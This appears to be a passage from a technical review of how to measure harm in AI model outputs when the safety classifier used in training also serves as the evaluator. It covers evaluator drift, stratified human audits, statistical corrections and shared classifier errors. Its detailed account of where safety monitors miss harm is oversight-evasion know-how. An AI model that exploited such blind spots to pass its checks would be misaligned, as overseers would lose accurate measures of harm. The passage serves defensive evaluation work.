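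In the table, retrained probes did slightly worse than held-out ones in two conditions and much worse in the third. These results do not support the researchers' further conclusion that retraining restores accuracy and so makes a stock of held-out probes largely unnecessary. Retrained probes possibly did worse because a detoxified model produces few toxic examples. If the new probes also learned from 500 replies, only about 55 of those replies would have been toxic in the Detoxify condition. The conclusion fits a second experiment better, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with a penalty based on one probe's score. Afterwards, the AUC was 0.942 for the training probe, 0.947 for held-out probes and 0.973 for retrained ones. All the results come from a single random seed, and the toxicity rates from 100 prompts, so small differences mean little.

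Every probe was trained on Detoxify's labels, and Detoxify also measured the toxic replies. A high AUC therefore shows that a probe agrees with Detoxify. The held-out probes had separate weights, examples and access, but their labels came from the same source and they measured the same construct. Any veiled insult that Detoxify missed counted as harmless throughout the study.

Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered the probes' scores for toxic and harmless replies alike while preserving their order. The same may happen with other classifiers. AUC depends only on that order, so it hardly changes, but a classifier that keeps its old threshold will miss more toxic replies. The developer has to reset the threshold on labelled responses from the finished model, then apply the new threshold to the original model's responses as well.

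### Why the evaluator needs a fixed version

A comparison between two models is not valid if the evaluator changes between them. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much this had affected work with Perspective. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. They reported that the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%, although their own counts, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

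Many of the changes in Perspective's scores look like corrections. The score for a line about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the opening of a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Perspective had improved, and anyone comparing new scores with old ones would have mistaken the improvement for a drop in toxicity.

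The same thing happened within a single benchmark, HELM, which compares language models on many tasks. HELM was only about six months old and had scored each of its 37 models when that model was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' saved output in April 2023, the share of toxic text changed for just 13 models, but 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while the least toxic models hardly changed rank.

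Research on detoxification was more exposed, because authors often copied baseline scores from earlier papers. When the same text from a method called UDDIA was rescored within months of publication, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new method that performed no better than UDDIA would have seemed almost ten points better when compared with the published score.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise authors to publish their models' output with the date of scoring, and to rescore earlier work before comparing against it. Benchmark maintainers should keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, every earlier model needs rescoring. For a guard model, the recorded version has to include the policy prompt and the threshold as well as the weights, since changing any of them can change the verdicts.

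A fixed evaluator goes out of date as slurs and coded language change. The developer can replace it openly by scoring the saved output of old and new models with both the old and new evaluators and reporting both sets of results.

### What a successor to Perspective would need

Hartmann and colleagues draw up ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective. Three bear directly on circular evaluation:

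- Independence: the tool should be open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates.
- Versioning: every result should record the model, dataset and metric behind it, with a version that others can cite.
- A stated construct: the tool's documentation should define what it measures, under what conditions, and where that definition stops applying.

The other seven call for considering the speaker and context, making the score reflect disagreement between people, validating each language separately, giving auditors access to the weights and training data, defining toxicity together with affected communities, publishing audits and their consequences, and dividing the funding among several institutions.

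They judge that no available classifier both has fixed versions and states the construct it measures. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's loose definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a name that always points to the latest model, so the model behind it may change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definitions from a policy prompt, so whoever writes the prompt decides what the tool measures, and few people track prompt versions.

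For the guard models, this criticism applies more to common practice than to the tools. A developer can save the open weights, fix the prompt and publish both to create a versioned evaluator with a written definition. The developer must still test whether the evaluator applies that definition correctly. Until a successor exists, Hartmann and colleagues similarly recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with clear versions and calibrated scores.

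Keeping an evaluator independent is in tension with letting outsiders check it. Anyone can use an open evaluator as a reward or a filter, and once many developers do, it is no longer separate from the models it scores. Free access alone was enough for this to happen to Perspective. A secret evaluator avoids this, but outsiders can't check its errors or which other classifiers it is related to. A benchmark could partly achieve both goals by training a new evaluator for each round and releasing it once the results are out.

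### What independence costs

A new evaluator often uses a different policy on what counts as harmful, which may be one reason four classifiers flagged such different shares of the same training images. Developers can get a baseline by scoring the original model with the new evaluator, but if the policies differ, the measured change may still be in a kind of harm that training didn't target.

A less accurate independent evaluator can introduce more error than reusing the training classifier. In the example of 1,000 responses, harm fell by 72%, but the training classifier showed a 90% fall. An independent evaluator that catches 60% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 16.0% of responses before training and 8.1% after, a fall of about half. That understates the improvement by about 22 percentage points, while the training classifier overstates it by 18. When deciding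 whether to release the model, understating progress is safer than overstating it. But it can also lead the developer to train longer than necessary, and a model that already refuses too much would then refuse more.

Some evaluators don't score everything they are given. *It's Just a Small Weapon* had to use another company's model to score material that the provider of its main harm judge blocked. The results barely changed, but the blocked items could easily have been the most harmful ones.

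The drawback that is hardest to estimate comes from undisclosed ties between classifiers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) notes that TypeSafe has not published Jev's weights, architecture, size or training data. A developer therefore cannot look up what Jev has in common with a guard model. Ties can also be hidden in a benchmark. François and colleagues describe an early safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons as based on Llama Guard classifiers. A developer who trained a model with Llama Guard and then reported its result on that benchmark would be evaluating it circularly, perhaps without knowing it.

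## Estimating what every classifier misses

When every classifier passes a harmful response, their verdicts don't distinguish it from a harmless one, so a person has to read it. In a human audit, people label a sample of a model's outputs, and the developer uses their labels to estimate how much harm the remaining outputs contain.

The sample has to include responses that the classifiers passed. In the example of 1,000 responses, the classifier flagged 16 after training, and all 16 were harmful. Auditors who read only those would find no mistakes and would miss the other 40 harmful responses, which were among the 984 that the classifier passed.

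### Drawing the sample

Labeling a random sample of passed responses is the simplest audit, but it needs many labels because misses are rare. If 1% of the passed responses are harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Stratified sampling gets more out of the same number of labels. The developer sorts the responses into groups, or strata, by classifier score, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of its stratum. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, write the estimate as

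θ = Σ (Nₕ / N) ȳₕ,

where Nₕ is the number of responses in stratum *h*, N is the total and ȳₕ is the average human label in the sample from that stratum, here the share labelled harmful.

Suppose the trained model in the example writes 100,000 responses, and the developer can pay for 1,000 labels:

| Stratum | Share of all responses | Labelled | Found harmful | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
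| Flagged | 1.6% | 50 | 50 | 1.6% |
| Passed, higher scores | 10.0% | 300 | 75 | 2.5% |
| Passed, lower scores | 88.4% | 650 | 11 | 1.5% |

The contributions add up to 5.6%, the true rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 13.6%, because the sample contains far more high-scoring responses than the model's output does. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. A simple random sample would need about 2,000 labels to be as precise.

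The developer can use the same classifier that shaped the model to form the strata. If its scores sort the responses badly, the margin of error grows, but the estimate stays unbiased because only the human labelers judge what counts as harmful.

Labelling very few low-scoring responses can make the estimate unreliable. With 100 labels in the bottom stratum instead of 650, there would be an 18% chance of finding no harm there, and each harmful response found would add 0.9 points to the estimate. Liu and colleagues saw this risk in real data on human preferences between answers and on whether cited evidence supported an answer. Shifting labels toward some strata reduced the error in some datasets but increased it in others, where human judgements varied among items with confident scores. A classifier used in training is likely to produce such scores, since the harm that remains is mostly the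 kind it misses.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with labels allocated in proportion to the size of each stratum. Once they had divided the scores into ten bands, the best further statistical correction of the kind they tested reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. They also tried using a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. When they pooled both batches, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

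Pinterest samples this way every day to estimate how many views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for more than a year. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views times the sum of its risk score and a small constant. The system never uses the risk score as a label, and its estimate weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection.

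The constant gives low-scoring posts a chance of entering the audit sample, including posts that the risk model scored at zero, which could otherwise never be chosen. With a constant of 0.05 and equal views, a post scored 0.95 is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one scored 0, and counts a twentieth as much.

Most of Pinterest's labels come from a language model, which also misses some cases. Before launching a measurement, the company checks the model's labels against experts' labels and against majority votes of three human labels, and it keeps checking samples afterwards.

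### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows a classifier's error rates can work backwards from the share of responses it flags. The epidemiologists' version of this calculation, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, is

true rate = (p − f) / (s − f),

where p is the share flagged, s is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses that the classifier flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

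The formula assumes that the error rates hold for the responses the classifier is scoring now, and circular evaluation breaks this assumption. In the example, the classifier flags 1.6% of responses after training and raises no false alarms. With the old recall of 80%, the corrected rate is 1.6% / 0.80 = 2.0%. But recall has fallen to 16 of 56, or about 29%, which gives a corrected rate of 5.6%.

Using the recall measured before training does not correct the exaggerated improvement. It raises the rate before training from 16% to 20% and the rate after training from 1.6% to 2.0%, so the apparent fall is still 90%. The developer has to measure recall again on the trained model, which means finding harmful responses that the classifier missed. A random audit of 1,000 responses would contain only about 56 harmful ones, so the 95% interval for recall would run from about 17% to 40%. The corrected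 rate could then be between 4% and almost 10%.

A judge's error rates can differ sharply between models even when nobody has trained on its verdicts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. He summarised each judge by the denominator of the formula, s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on just one model, one comparison confidently favoured the worse model.

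More labels do not help if they come from the wrong responses. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about an audit of 288 items and a separate set of 300 that the researchers wanted to score. A larger audit would have narrowed the interval, but the estimate would still have relied on the error rates being the same in both sets.

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true rate is 0.1%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate. Estimating such a small false-alarm rate, f, takes many labels, and a poor estimate can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labels for estimating the judge's specificity (1 − f), and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

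The correction also fails when the classifier flags nothing, because there is no signal to scale up. This happened with a judge of customer transactions in *Catching One in Five* (2026). A developer who trains a model until the reward classifier flags none of its output has the same problem.

### Adding the errors that an audit finds

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption that error rates carry over. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the classifier's average verdict on all N responses and correct it with the errors found in a random audit of n responses:

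θ = average of f over all N responses + average of (y − f) over the n audited ones.

Here f is 1 if the classifier flags a response and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if people label the response harmful and 0 otherwise. A miss therefore contributes +1 to the second average, and a false alarm −1.

In the example, the classifier flags 1.6% of the 100,000 responses. An audit of 1,000 finds 40 misses and no false alarms, an average difference of 4 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.6%. The 95% margin of error is

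1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000),

or about 1.2 points. Uncertainty in the 1.6% adds almost nothing, because it rests on so many responses.

This method requires that the audit be a random sample of the responses in question, that nobody has tuned the classifier on the audit's labels, and that the labels are right. The classifier need not be accurate or independent of training, so a developer can use the training classifier here without biasing the result. With audits of 1,000 responses before and after training, the estimated fall in harm would be 72%, plus or minus about 6 points, which clearly excludes the 90% fall measured with the classifier.

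A compromised classifier makes the estimate less precise. If people labelled 1,000 responses without any classifier, the margin of error would be 1.4 points, so using one saves about 27% of the labels needed for a given precision. The same classifier would have saved 76% on the original model's output. The classifier saves labels because it agrees with people about which responses are harmful, and training removed mostly the harm on which they agreed.

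A very poor classifier can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone would. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by scaling down the classifier's contribution. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains that, with the right scaling, the confidence interval is never wider than the one from human labels alone.

### How many labels a classifier can save

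Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

In safety terms, let *b* be the share of the model's responses that are truly safe and *a* the share on which the classifier's verdict is right. Let ρ be the correlation between the classifier's verdicts and the true labels. The proof has two steps:

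1. No unbiased estimate that combines a random audit with any number of classifier verdicts can be worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels.
2. If *a* is at least 50% but no higher than *b*, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2.

The condition in the second step means the classifier errs at least as often as the model produces harmful responses. As models become safer, more classifiers meet it. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, any classifier with an accuracy between 50% and 99% meets the condition.

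The classifier in the example narrowly fails to meet the condition, since it errs on 4.0% of responses and 5.6% are harmful. A more general version of the theorem would then cap the multiplier at 2.8. The actual multiplier is 1.4, which shows that a classifier can fall well below the cap.

Dorner and colleagues found the same in experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers. The multiplier was usually below two, often well below. The main exception was when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2. High accuracy doesn't guarantee label savings either. In the example, a classifier that passed every response would be right 94.4% of the time but save no labels.

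The theorem assumes a uniform random sample, so stratified sampling can do better. In the paper's tests of strong models, however, adding classifier verdicts to a stratified audit rarely saved more than half the labels. The theorem also does not apply where judging a response is much easier than producing a good one. Spotting a slur may be such a case, but recognising subtly dangerous medical advice probably isn't.

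### Estimating from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many harmful responses two classifiers have both missed. If the first classifier finds n₁ harmful responses, the second finds n₂ and both find m of them, the estimated total is

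n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose 100 responses are harmful and each of two classifiers finds 80 of them. If their errors are independent, the two sets will share about 64 responses, and the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. Together the classifiers have found 96 different harmful responses, so the estimate is correct that both missed another four.

The method is attractive because people have to check only the flagged responses. Without that check, false alarms would inflate the estimate. If each classifier also flagged ten harmless responses, with none in common, the estimate without checking would be 90 × 90 / 64, or about 127.

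The method's weakness is that it assumes the two classifiers make independent errors. If they tend to miss the same responses, they will also find more of the same ones, which lowers the estimate. With an overlap of 75, the estimate is 80 × 80 / 75, or about 85. Together the classifiers have found 85 different harmful responses, so the estimate implies that they missed almost none, when they actually missed 15. With an error correlation of 0.45, as between Jev and the guard models, the estimate would be 90.

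Using the training classifier makes the underestimate worse. After training, the classifier in the example finds 16 harmful responses, and a related classifier finds the same 16 plus 10 others. The estimate is 16 × 26 / 16 = 26, less than half of the true total of 56.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar failure in Dawid–Skene, a more elaborate method that infers classifiers' error rates from how often they agree and also assumes their errors are independent. On film reviews, it underestimated the shared error of most pairs of models.

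Adding classifiers helps only if some of them catch the kind of harm the others miss. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese questions and answers and found that all seven missed most of the unsafe examples of one kind of disguised response. Capture-recapture would leave many of these out of its estimated total, so when classifiers share errors and people have checked the flags, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum.

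### Checks that need no new labels

Human labels are slow and costly, so researchers have looked for ways to detect or correct shared errors without them. In machine translation, Pombal and colleagues try to predict what the compromised metric would have scored if it had not influenced the system. Their method, MintAdjust, has three steps:

1. Collect translations from a system that the compromised metric, COMET, did not influence, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
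2. Train a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict the COMET score of each translation from the other scores.
3. Apply this predictor to the translations from the influenced system, and use its output in place of the real COMET scores.

If COMET overrates a translation and the other metrics do not, the predicted score will be lower than the real one.

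The gains were small. MintAdjust and plain COMET both scored 0.828 on how well they reproduced human rankings of the influenced system against its rivals. Among only the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. Training the predictor on translations from all the other systems raised the overall score to 0.835, and using only metrics that read a reference translation raised it further, to 0.866. But the researchers compared many combinations on the same data, so the best score may be partly due to luck.

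A developer could use the same procedure to predict Llama Guard's verdicts from those of other safety classifiers. This would fail for harm that the other classifiers also miss, because their scores would not reflect it. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the other metrics are distorted too, though less than the compromised one. The method also needs output from a model that the classifier did not influence, and such models are hard to find once many developers filter their data with that classifier. Because the method predicts the classifier's own earlier behaviour, even a perfect prediction would restore its recall in the example only to 80%, giving an estimate of 4.5% instead of the true 5.6%.

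Gorbett and colleagues look for contradictions instead. They give two models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which the researchers can count without knowing which claim is true.

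They illustrate the limits with an example of 100 such pairs, in which the two models both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, and the check finds the contradiction. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, which the check can't distinguish from two correct answers. The true rate of shared error is 10%, but the check shows only that it is at least 6%.

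After the researchers removed the models' general tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% in probes of their internal activations. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the check can find almost nothing even when that model shares many errors with another.

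A developer could ask two guard models whether a response is harmful and, separately, whether it is harmless. If both models answered yes to both questions, that would prove they shared an error, but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. The check would not catch a guard model that reliably mistakes a veiled insult for a harmless remark, because its two answers would be consistent. Classifiers such as Perspective return a single score, so there is no second answer to compare.

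Further analysis of the same verdicts cannot close this gap. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of consistent shared errors cannot be worked out from unlabelled answers, because swapping which claim is true turns a correct agreement into a shared error without changing any answer. The alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) has the same limit. It uses disagreements between judges to prove that at least one falls below a required accuracy, but it cannot confirm that judges who agree are right.

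### What human labels leave open

Every estimate built on an audit treats human labels as the truth, but people often disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that human experts agreed about 80% of the time in a well-known collection of chatbot comparisons. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents and had experts review 50 that its classifier was unsure about. The experts judged 22 to be flawed and 19 harmless, and disagreed about the other 9.

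Disagreement among annotators can change an estimate more than sampling error does. If annotators split evenly on 15 of the 56 harmful responses in the example, the rate of harm is 4.1% or 5.6%, depending on how the developer settles the ties, and the report should give both figures. The number of confirmed misses in the Jev audit also depended on which annotator the researchers followed.

Asking several people about each response reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but a fixed budget then covers fewer responses. With three labels each, a budget of 1,000 labels covers 333 responses, and the margin of error in prediction-powered inference grows from 1.2 points to 2.1. Human votes do at least add more information than language models' votes. The formula that gave Kohli's nine models 2.2 effective votes gave the human annotators of the same sentences 5.8.

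Annotators' false alarms deserve as much attention as the classifier's. If annotators wrongly label 1% of harmless responses as harmful, the measured rate in the example rises by about 0.9 percentage points. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same error rate would make the measured rate about 11 times the true rate.

The labels also have to be independent of the classifier. In the study of recommendation systems, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls annotators toward agreeing with it. In a safety audit, the same bias would hide the misses the audit is supposed to find. Auditors can avoid this by withholding the classifier's scores from annotators and mixing flagged and passed responses in random order.

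Some sets of labels described as ground truth come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality examples, and that a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. If a safety audit labelled examples this way using a model related to the training classifier, the labels could contain the misses that the two models share.

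Reading harmful material can distress annotators, and efficient sampling exposes them to more of it. In the example, annotators read 136 harmful responses in the stratified audit, compared with about 56 in a random sample of the same size. A developer can reduce this exposure by having them label fewer flagged responses, since the classifier is usually right about those and they add little to the uncertainty.

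Finally, a guideline can repeat the classifier's own definition of what to flag, as Jigsaw's instructions did for the raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues. Auditors who use Llama Guard's list of categories will likewise mark harm that the list omits as safe, and no estimator can recover that harm from their labels.

Pinterest measures violations of its written policy, so it counts a flag on unpleasant but permitted content as an error. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the developer wants to claim. To claim that a model is safe in a broader sense, the developer needs a second definition, written without reference to the classifier, and should have people apply it to at least part of the sample.
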